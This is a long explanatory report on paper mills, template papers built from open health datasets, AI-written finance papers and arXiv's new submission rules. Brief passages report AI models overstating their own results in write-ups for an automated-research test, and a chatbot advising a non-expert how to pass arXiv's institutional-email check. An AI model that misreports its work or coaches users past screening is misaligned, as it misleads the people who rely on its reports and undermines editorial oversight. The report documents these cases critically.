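It is less certain that fraud itself grew so quickly. Experts have been looking harder, and Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may have existed long before anyone detected it. Either way, journals are not keeping up. Of 29,956 suspect papers the team could find in OpenAlex, journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%). The team expects that journals will only ever retract about a quarter of all suspected mill papers.

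### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

Expert lists contain only papers that somebody has examined. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the problem extends, using software trained to recognise the style of mill papers. From titles and abstracts, the software flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024.

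The team fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that can learn to classify text, on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as mill products and on 2,202 controls. The model scores each sentence for its resemblance to mill papers, and the software flags papers based on their average score.

Scancar and colleagues set aside some of these papers for testing. The classifier caught 239 of the 276 mill papers (87%) and wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 controls (4.4%). In a second test, on papers with evidence of image manipulation, it caught 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 controls (0.9%).

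Either false-alarm rate would be small for a single journal, but across 2.6 million papers the difference between them amounts to tens of thousands of flags. If m is the true number of mill papers and r is the share of genuine papers that the classifier wrongly flags, then 0.87m + r(2,647,471 − m) must equal 261,245. The table gives m for three values of r.

| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | False flags as a share of all flags | Mill papers, including missed ones |
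|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (second test) | 21,000 | 241,000 | 8% | 277,000 |
| 4.4% (first test) | 108,000 | 153,000 | 41% | 176,000 |
| 7.5% (assumed) | 192,000 | 69,000 | 74% | 79,000 |

The last row starts from an earlier estimate that mills produce 3% of papers in biology and medicine. If the same share held for cancer research, the classifier would have to wrongly flag one genuine paper in 13. Scancar and colleagues suggest that about 30% of flags would be false if mills produced 10% of cancer papers. But with the error rates from the first test, those two figures would mean about 334,000 flags, many more than the classifier raised.

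The error rate could be as high as 7.5% because the controls were not ordinary papers. To avoid including undetected mill papers, the team took about a third of the training controls from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four leading journals, and most of the rest from highly cited Taiwanese work. Only 101 came from mainland China, all published in the same four journals. The controls in the second test also came from the Nordic countries and those journals. Nobody has measured how often the classifier wrongly flags routine, honest papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals, and it flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers.

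Scancar and colleagues argue that their classifier is not simply detecting Chinese authors' writing style. They point out that 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, against 47% of the whole test set. This comparison proves little, because about half of the test set consists of controls, apparently few of them with first authors in China, so roughly nine in ten of all the mill papers in the set must have had first authors there. Better evidence for the classifier is that it flagged about 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong genetic sequences or doubtful cell lines, without access to those findings.

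A flag is a reason to examine a paper more closely, but it does not prove that a mill produced it. The paper might be genuine work that a mill copied, or its author might have imitated the style of published mill papers. Labels based on retractions are also imperfect, because publishers require different standards of evidence for retraction.

The overall trend is more informative. The share of papers flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s, and even in the top tenth of journals it passed 10% in 2022. However, most of the training papers date from 2013 to 2023, so the classifier may miss older templates. The number of flags fell slightly after 2022. Publishers may have become better at stopping mills, and databases may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Mills may also have switched to language models, whose output a classifier trained on templated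 papers is not designed to detect.

### Fake papers in medical evidence

Doctors usually rely on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often combine their results, and on treatment guidelines that draw on those reviews. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 reviews in the life sciences against 10,409 retracted mill papers. After reading the full text of the matches, they found that 299 reviews (0.15%) had used at least one of these papers as evidence.

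That is a low rate, and 256 of the 299 reviews relied on only one mill paper. But Tang and Cai could count only papers that journals had already retracted. If reviews cite unretracted mill papers just as often, and journals have retracted about 29% of suspected mill papers, the true rate might be around 0.5%. Some of the contamination was avoidable, because 124 of the 385 citations were made after the mill paper had been retracted. The US government cited one contaminated review, among other documents, when it added uterine cancer to the conditions covered by its World Trade Center health programme in 2023. Tang and Cai did not test whether removing the mill papers would change any review's conclusions, so their study gives no reason to think the government's decision was wrong.

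*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* covered retracted clinical trials of every kind, not only mill products. Excluding these trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the affected meta-analyses, which combine trial results, and changed the statistical significance of 16.0% of the results. The study also found that misleading reviews had informed 157 guideline documents. Only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

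Mill papers also reach readers outside medicine. An analysis of nearly 2,000 papers from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, an authorship-for-sale scheme posing as a research group, found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them (Retraction Watch, *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more*, 2026). A high citation count does not show that a paper is legitimate, because mills can sell citations too. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers.

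### Hindawi and the publishers' defences

The largest clean-up so far came after the publisher Wiley bought Hindawi. Over two years, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals, Scancar and colleagues report. Wiley later began screening submissions with a new tool, which flagged as many as one in seven at hundreds of its journals, according to an article cited by Richardson and colleagues. Wiley also stopped offering the public bulk download of Hindawi articles that Richardson and colleagues had used to identify suspicious editors. Copies survive elsewhere, but outsiders will find it harder to run the same kind of check on newer papers.

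Screening before publication can keep mill papers from reaching readers, but its value depends on the share of submissions that come from paper mills. Reported shares range from 2% to 46%. If a journal screened 1,000 manuscripts using a classifier with the error rates from Scancar's first test, a 46% share would lead it to flag about 400 mill papers and 24 genuine ones, so 94% of the flagged papers would come from mills. At 2%, it would flag 17 mill papers and 43 genuine ones, so most of the authors under suspicion would be innocent.

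Three journals are trying out the classifier, and their editors never reject a paper on its result alone. The editors don't tell authors about a flag, and the team has kept the software private, in case mills learn to avoid detection. This secrecy probably helps for a while, but it also means that honest authors can't respond to a flag, and other researchers can't easily test the classifier on the ordinary papers that its controls left out.

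Some signs of fraud should remain detectable even if the writing in fraudulent papers improves. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) proposes looking for the unnatural co-author networks that form when strangers buy places on the same paper. To disguise these networks, mills would have to recruit genuine collaborators, which is expensive. The method works less well when a mill sells only to people in one country. In the five ARDA journals that Richardson and colleagues checked, only about 10% of publications had authors from more than one country.

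Investigators can also match advertisements to published papers, as Abalkina did. International Publisher noticed the monitoring and added 17,763 fake contracts to its website, with titles based on real published articles. An investigator who trusted them might have accused thousands of innocent authors, but these fakes were easy to spot because each listed a price of zero and had no working purchase button. Other mills change a paper's title before publication.

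Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, want journals to require open data. A mill would then have to fabricate a plausible dataset as well as a paper, and anyone could check the dataset for faults. The requirement does little against weak papers made from real public health data, which are already open.

Sanctions after publication remain far too slow. Web of Science and Scopus each remove about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers, and brokers such as ARDA easily find replacements. Richardson and colleagues want separate bodies to detect, investigate and punish fraud, because journals and universities have an interest in the outcome. They also want paid staff and better technology for work that now falls largely to volunteers, some of whom have faced legal threats for it.

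## Template papers: open health data and automated finance research

Many weak papers based on public data are template papers, in which an author puts new variables into a fixed study design and text structure. The data are genuine, and the author may have run the analysis correctly and broken no rule, so journals have few grounds to retract the paper.

The best-known source is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in two-year cycles. In each cycle, about 10,000 new participants answer questions and have physical examinations and laboratory tests. The latest release covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages automate much of the analysis.

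### One predictor, one disease

A template paper on NHANES usually reports an association between one predictor, such as blood cadmium or a diet score, and one disease, such as depression. Most authors use logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of the disease change as the predictor rises. They run it several times, adding adjustments for factors such as age, sex, smoking and education. They then check the p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed. If it is below 5%, the result counts as statistically significant and they write it up. The next paper needs only a different predictor or disease.

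Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups build a grid of variables and search it for significant correlations, with no hypothesis in mind. Seven hundred variables make 244,650 possible pairs.

To count such papers, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched the databases PubMed and Scopus for titles containing "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. They kept studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition and excluded those that analysed several predictors together.

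They found 341 papers in 147 journals. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Authors at Chinese institutions led 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and 292 of the 316 published since then.

This rise began before ChatGPT, so language models cannot explain its start. Suchak and colleagues infer AI assistance from the speed and sameness of the output, but they did not test the papers for machine-written text. They do not attribute any individual paper to a paper mill. Their search was narrow, so the true number of template papers is probably much higher than 341.

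### Why so many findings may be false

Suppose researchers test 200 pairs of predictor and disease, 10 of which are really related. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship, their studies find 8 of the 10. At the 5% threshold, chance also produces a significant result for 9.5 of the other 190 pairs, on average. Journals seldom publish studies that find nothing, so about 17.5 findings are publishable, and only 46% of them are true. This can happen without any cheating, and a reader who sees one paper has no way of knowing about the other 199 tests.

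Researchers who know how many tests they have run can use a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. Analysing each pair in several ways and reporting the best result makes false findings more likely. The second row of the table shows the case where this raises the chance of a false finding to 20% and every real relationship is found.

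| How researchers test the 200 pairs | Real relationships found | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis per pair, 5% threshold | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| Several analyses per pair, best one reported | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| One analysis per pair, 0.025% threshold | 2 | 0.05 | 98% |

The strict threshold removes nearly all the false findings but also misses eight of the ten real relationships. Getting back to 80% power would require about 2.6 times as many participants.

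Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to the 28 papers on depression, the most-studied disease in their collection. The papers linked depression to different factors, with little or no overlap, and none had allowed for the others' tests. The method limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It ranks the results by p-value and sets a limit for each rank that depends on the total number of tests. With 28 tests, the fourteenth-strongest result needed a p-value below about 0.0064 but had 0.008, and only the 13 stronger results passed.

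A finding that fails the correction may still be right. Two of the papers linked depression to physical activity, and one passed while the other, with a p-value of 0.032, failed. The number of tests to count is also debatable. The team counted only the 28 published associations, because nobody knows how many others researchers tried and dropped. Counting those would make the limits stricter.

The original p-values alone suggest that chance or selective analysis produced many of the significant results. Thirteen of the 28, or 46%, lie between 0.02 and 0.05. The expected share would be only about 15%, or four of the 28, if every association were real and the studies had 80% power, and 60% if no association were real.

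### Choosing the years

An analyst can get a lower p-value by choosing which survey years to include. Ten NHANES cycles cover 1999 to 2018, and there are 55 ways to pick one or more consecutive cycles from them, before considering subgroups such as women or people over 60. Because these analyses overlap, they give fewer than 55 independent chances of a false finding, but far more than one.

Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts. They compared the years each paper used with the years for which NHANES had the necessary data. Four papers used all the available years and ten did not. Two of those ten studied diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

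This evidence is circumstantial. The authors may have had unstated reasons, and the comparison can't show that anyone tried other years first. But readers can't rule that out, so Suchak and colleagues want authors to use the full dataset or justify leaving part of it out.

### Six papers, one dataset

Stricter thresholds do not help when an association is real but misleading. Poor diet, for example, might lower a person's vitamin D and also accompany depression, so vitamin D and depression would be linked in the data even if taking vitamin D did nothing for depression. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes an NHANES analysis in which this link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. It also identifies three simpler NHANES papers that reported the link. On Google Scholar, the three had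 30 citations and the more careful analysis had 2.

Maupin and colleagues searched 3,465 NHANES papers on a list of common topics for groups that examined the same predictor and disease, with only small differences in years or age range. They found 411 such papers, which covered 156 pairings. Three were from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Six papers in one year linked an antioxidant score to chronic kidney disease. In 67 cases, a journal published a paper on a pairing it had already covered.

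Six papers on one survey mostly repeat the same evidence, and any flaw in the survey affects all of them. A reader who counts papers will be too confident in the result. The evidence would be strong if six teams had each recruited their own patients and got the same answer.

Maupin and colleagues think the only plausible explanation for the overall surge is that authors are buying papers from a common source. That seems too strong, because they concede that they can't distinguish paper mills from researchers who use AI to work outside their field and don't know that others have done the same analysis. Some teams submitted their papers at almost the same time, so they could not have read each other's work.

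### Other health datasets

NHANES was one of several affected sources. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health and biology datasets in their titles or abstracts. They fitted a forecasting model to the counts from 2014 to 2022, projected it to 2025, and looked for datasets whose actual count was above the model's 95% range.

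The nine datasets that stood out yielded 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total was 11,577 more than the model had predicted. That excess depends on the model's forecast, but a cruder check gives a similar figure. The number of papers mentioning "genomics", which the team used as a control, grew 1.4-fold over the same period. At that rate, the nine datasets would have yielded about 12,300 fewer papers in 2025.

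Titles also became more alike. In papers using CDC WONDER, an American database of deaths and other health statistics, the share of titles that included "trends" rose from 20% to 69%. Chinese affiliations accounted for most of the growth in papers, but authors in Pakistan went from 1 paper using CDC WONDER to 553. American authors drove the growth in papers using TriNetX, a database of hospital records that universities and companies license.

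None of this shows that the extra papers are bad. Spick and colleagues did not read them individually, and they point out that UK Biobank, one of the nine, has released new data that could attract honest work. They estimate that half of the 2025 output was excess, meaning beyond expected growth, but the share that is misleading is unknown.

The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From* (2026) advises systematic reviewers to watch for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, missing corrections for multiple tests, and study plans that were not registered in advance. Reviewers will have to check for these signs by hand, because such papers appear in indexed journals and turn up in ordinary searches.

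### What journals and data holders have done

The pressure on journals was greatest in drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database, FAERS, holds 31.8 million voluntary reports of suspected side effects. Researchers use it to check whether people report a side effect more often for one drug than for others. The method can't measure risk, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble or how many problems went unreported. But it can give early warnings, as when one such analysis suggested a link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer, which later studies supported.

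According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), researchers published about 100 studies based on the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) in 2021 and 600 in 2024. One listed pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, a drug prescribed to treat that condition. In 2024 the journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 FAERS studies, nearly 60% of its output, despite rejecting more than 80% of such submissions. In July 2025 it stopped considering uninvited FAERS studies.

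Frontiers, whose journals had published 22% of the papers in Suchak's collection, has instead required since May 2025 that authors who analyse public health datasets confirm their results in independent data. One of its journals, Frontiers in Pharmacology, rejected 739 FAERS submissions between July 2024 and September 2025, and published nine after it updated its guidelines in 2025. In the example of 200 pairs, a second test on new data, with the same power and threshold, would leave about 6.4 real findings and 0.5 false ones, so 93% would be true. But it wouldn't remove a misleading association such as the one between vitamin D and depression, which would probably appear in the second dataset too.

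Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, ask authors for five declarations. They must list every paper each co-author has published from such datasets in the previous three years, explain what is original in the new paper, list similar studies of the same data, describe how they dealt with multiple tests, and state where they used AI. The journal relies on honest answers, but a false declaration at least gives it grounds to act later. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, tightened its standards on research questions and on how old a dataset may be. NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* reports that two major publishers now automatically reject most papers based on public health data.

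Blanket rejection harms researchers in poorer countries. Rudan and colleagues point out that these researchers can now use datasets their own institutions could never have afforded, and they warn editors against judging submissions by country. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University defended FAERS research and argued for stricter review instead of a ban.

It is too early to tell whether the restrictions have reduced the number of template papers or moved them elsewhere. The number of papers on FAERS broke from its earlier trend in 2024, a year after the number on NHANES did, and the growth in CDC WONDER and TriNetX papers was greatest in 2025. Spick and colleagues saw no sign that authors were abandoning the older datasets. Published papers are likely to stay published. Retraction Watch knew of only two retractions of FAERS papers by September 2025,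 one of them because a co-author had not consented. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who studies these papers, said they were hard to retract "because there is no fraud".

Suchak and colleagues recommended that data providers issue access keys and require every paper to quote an account number, as UK Biobank does with its applications. NHANES still did not require registration when Maupin and colleagues wrote in December 2025. According to *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* (2025), people still judge data providers' policies mainly by how much data they make available and to how many people.

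Access rules may help less than their supporters hope. Five of Spick's nine datasets already require an application, credentials or a licence, although anyone can use some genetic results from two of them, UK Biobank and FinnGen. The number of papers on two open genetic databases, the 1000 Genomes Project and gnomAD, grew by only 10 to 20%. Genetics had its own flood of false findings years ago, and Spick and colleagues credit its recovery partly to far stricter significance thresholds, which journals can impose without the data provider's help.

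### 288 finance papers

The health studies could only infer how authors had produced their papers. For *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), the finance professors Novy-Marx and Velikov built their own process for producing papers and published all its output. They began with 31,460 signals, which are numbers calculated from companies' accounts that might predict which shares will do well. After removing duplicates and signals with too little data, they had 17,074.

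Novy-Marx and Velikov first sorted shares into ten groups by each signal and compared the returns of the top and bottom groups. The difference was significant at the 5% level for 7,102 signals, compared with about 850 expected by chance. They then used broader groups and gave larger companies more weight, because results that depend on tiny companies are often unreliable. This left 640 signals, and 183 remained after they adjusted for six factors already known to affect returns. Finally, they compared these with more than 200 predictors from the finance literature and kept 96.

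One language model named the signals, for example calling the ratio of current assets to earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) "Operating Liquidity Margin". A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three complete papers about each signal, each with a different economic explanation. The statistical work took about a day of computing, and writing the 288 papers took minutes. The models sometimes cited works that do not exist.

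The final version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), appeared in the Journal of Economic Literature and covers 95 signals. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the newer model Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 380 papers, four per signal, in roughly 12 hours. That headline goes further than the 2025 working paper could support, because the working paper reported no blind comparison with human work. Novy-Marx and Velikov were still considering whether to ask finance professors to judge the theories.

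### Why a theory written afterwards is weaker evidence

For the later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov gave the model a different theoretical framework for each of the four papers. One was that information spreads slowly among investors. Another was consumption-based pricing, in which investors demand higher returns from shares that do badly when people have to cut their spending. Under the first theory, the extra return comes from a mistake that traders could exploit, while under the second it is fair payment for risk. The same numbers appear in both papers, each time as support for that paper's theory.

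A result supports a theory to the extent that it would have been less likely if the theory were false. Suppose an economist predicts in advance that companies with a high value of some signal will earn higher returns. If the theory is false, the returns will still go in the predicted direction about half the time. A correct prediction therefore doubles the odds that the theory is true. If the economist instead looks at the returns first and writes a theory to match, the theory will fit whether it is true or false, so the fit doesn't change the odds.

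The statistical evidence for the return pattern is unaffected, but the reader has no more reason to accept the explanation. The explanation matters to investors because a pattern caused by mispricing should shrink as traders exploit it, while one that compensates for risk can last. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite research by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who found that predictors from peer-reviewed papers kept only about half of their power in later data, much the same as predictors found by data mining, so the theories in the published papers seem to have added little.

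Scientists call this practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Novy-Marx and Velikov don't condemn it outright. They cite the story of Newton and the apple, in which the observation came first, and complain that referees push authors into HARKing by demanding an economic story for every pattern. Facts that are already known can support a theory. Einstein's general relativity explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists found this convincing because nothing in the theory could be adjusted to make it fit. A language model that can produce four explanations on request can adjust each one to fit the pattern, so the fit is much weaker evidence.

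As a remedy, Novy-Marx and Velikov propose judging a theory partly by the new predictions it makes. If a signal exists because information spreads slowly, for instance, the effect should be weaker for companies that many analysts follow, which researchers can check. Checking takes longer than writing another theory, so a journal that received four papers on each of 95 signals would still have a lot of work to do.

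### How good automated research is now

Novy-Marx and Velikov designed the tests themselves and left the naming and writing to the models. Newer systems do more of the research. The AI Scientist, an early example from 2024, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers that another AI system scored above a leading conference's acceptance threshold. Velikov told Penn State that with today's AI agents "the papers are much better" than those in the experiment.

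Two tests were harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results, a serious problem for anyone who has to screen such papers by reading them. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the method.

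Both tests involved open-ended questions, and a handful of trials is weak evidence about the average. AI has also produced sound, important results. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem, a fast and fully predictable method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

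The number of papers a system writes is therefore not a measure of their quality. A journal that refused all machine-generated work would reject the network algorithm as well as the 28th paper on depression.

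## arXiv: a preprint server limits what each author may submit

Journals can send a doubtful paper to reviewers, but preprint servers have to decide within a day or so, often after a glance. The largest of these servers, arXiv, is free to read. Physicists started it in 1991, and mathematicians and computer scientists gradually followed, according to Lemire's *Research paper overload* (2026). By 12 March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it introduced or tightened four rules to slow submissions.

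### One look at each paper

Volunteers with expertise in the subject check each submission before it appears. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator may screen 10 papers in about 10 minutes on a typical day. arXiv posts a paper unless a moderator steps in, which happens only when the paper is in the wrong subject category or does not look like real scholarship.

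Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that arXiv's moderation was less peer review than "career review". He said an experienced moderator could usually see at once whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. For example, a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong without mentioning the evidence for relativity would fail.

Language models have made a moderator's quick look less reliable. Ginsparg said that the abstract and even single paragraphs of a machine-written paper can read well, so a moderator finds the missing steps only by following the argument. Rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023, which Ginsparg blamed mainly on new submitters rather than on established authors lowering their standards.

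Ginsparg also worked on *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, a study published in Science in December 2025 that quantified this. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined about two million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author began using a language model, then tracked that author's output. Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over half more on the other two servers. The largest gains were among researchers who probably don't write English as a first language. The 24 to 89% estimate that Achim cites comes from this study. Some of the increase may not be due to the tools, since an author with a backlog of results has more reason to start using one.

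The study also found that, among papers apparently written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to later be published in a journal, while the reverse was true of AI-assisted papers. A moderator who still treated complex prose as a good sign would therefore favour some of the weaker papers.

### The load on each moderator

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its latest rule, reported 40,363 for September 2026, so monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

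Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while other categories roughly doubled, according to Avasthi (2026), who advocates open sharing of research. The economics blogger paulgp found that the number of new economics papers grew by 14% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 19% a year from 2024 to 2026. The blogger also warned that analysts who date papers by their latest revision will see a false surge. arXiv's monthly totals avoid this error because they count only new submissions.

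For a rough estimate of what the doubling means for moderators, suppose there are 240 of them (arXiv says only "hundreds") and that they take a closer look at 20% of submissions. Suppose also that a first look takes one minute, as in arXiv's description, and a closer look takes 20 minutes.

| Month | Submissions | First looks per moderator | Closer looks per moderator | Hours per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
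| September 2024 | 20,569 | 86 | 17 | 7 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 168 | 34 | 14 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 176 | 35 | 15 |

First looks take less than three hours a month even in the last row, and nearly all the extra time goes to doubtful papers. The share of papers that are doubtful is probably rising too. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of submissions held back for review had climbed even faster than rejections. If 30% needed a closer look, each moderator would have had about 50 such papers in September 2026. That is an average, and moderators in cs.AI who started with 17 doubtful papers a month and got no extra help would now have more than 100.

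### Reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that computer scientists could post review articles, which summarise a field, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had accepted them. The announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), described this as an updated moderation practice. arXiv had never officially accepted either type, though moderators used to let good ones through. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the new reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

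arXiv published no figures to support the rule, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, set out to supply them. They used a language model to sort computer science papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, based on titles and abstracts. They then estimated how many abstracts AI had written, using two detectors. One, called Alpha, estimates the share of AI text in a whole group of papers from the adjectives they use. The other, a commercial product called Pangram, judges each text separately.

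Elazar and Antoniak tested the detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of these papers. Alpha wrongly attributed 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the other papers to AI, so they corrected its later estimates for this error. The corrected estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% of reviews and 14.0% of other papers. For 2025 alone, Pangram's figures were further apart, at 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers.

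arXiv was therefore right that reviews contain more AI text. But computer scientists post about twelve other papers for every review, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that in 2025 AI wrote 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers, almost six times as many. Even if the rule had kept out every AI-written review, about 85% of the AI-written papers would have remained.

These totals are probably too high. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of them. This suggests that many authors use AI for the abstract but write much of the rest themselves. The sample includes only papers that arXiv posted, so it misses submissions that moderators rejected. Neither detector can distinguish a fabricated paper from a sound one whose author used AI for help with English.

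The evidence shows that the rule could reduce the moderation load only slightly, but Elazar and Antoniak go too far in concluding that it makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. The amount of AI text is a poor measure of moderators' work. A review with no new results offers readers less than a research paper does, whether or not AI wrote it, and moderators may take longer to judge whether it adds anything.

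Their stronger objection is that the rule affects some fields much more than others. They classified 49.2% of papers in the category Computers and Society as reviews or position papers, but only 2.4% in computer vision. Such papers must now wait for peer review, which can take months.

### New authors need an endorser

A first-time author used to need only an email address from a university or similar institution to submit to arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse the newcomer. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to a news digest by Library Learning Space (2026).

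Ginsparg had seen how weak the email test was when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot wrote an abstract and a complete paper with figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. When asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised registering with an institutional email address, which former students and hospital staff often have.

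The rule penalises capable people who don't know anyone in the field. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who complained to arXiv's support staff in January and proposed a provisional route, with an internal review, for papers by people without an endorser. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the problem is real for anyone outside a university. People without an endorser can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals, though an unknown website will have few readers.

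The endorsement rule has not stopped monthly submissions to arXiv from rising. They exceeded 30,000 for the first time in March and reached 40,363 in September. Newcomers may be finding endorsers easily, or the growth may now come from people who already had accounts. Nobody knows how much faster submissions would have risen without the rule.

### A year's ban for unchecked output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who then chaired arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes references to works that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones. Dietterich reasoned that readers can't trust anything else in a paper whose authors let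 such things through.

Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier that this was stricter enforcement of existing policy, not a new rule. arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. After the year is up, authors can apply for reinstatement. Some may then submit only work that a reputable journal or conference has accepted, usually until they have posted three such papers.

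All co-authors normally share responsibility, which gives each of them a reason to read the references before agreeing to a submission. arXiv makes exceptions for people listed without their knowledge and for collaborations with thousands of members, which it asks to identify and punish whoever posted the paper. Sigurðsson said that authors unconnected to a collaboration had sometimes listed all of it without telling it.

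Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of manuscripts with invented references may appear on arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, the ban becomes a weaker deterrent, because an author with a 1-in-50 chance of being caught faces, on average, about a week's suspension.

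The ban is also better at detecting carelessness than bad science. A paper mill can delete the chatbot's remarks and use software to check that every cited work exists, but the paper may still be worthless. The rule is still worth keeping because invented references are among the few faults that a moderator can prove in minutes.

### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month, in any category. It also allows each person only three active submissions at a time, a limit that the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) notes has been in place since 2024. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because they take up moderators' time too. Papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them, or that a co-author submits, do not count. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

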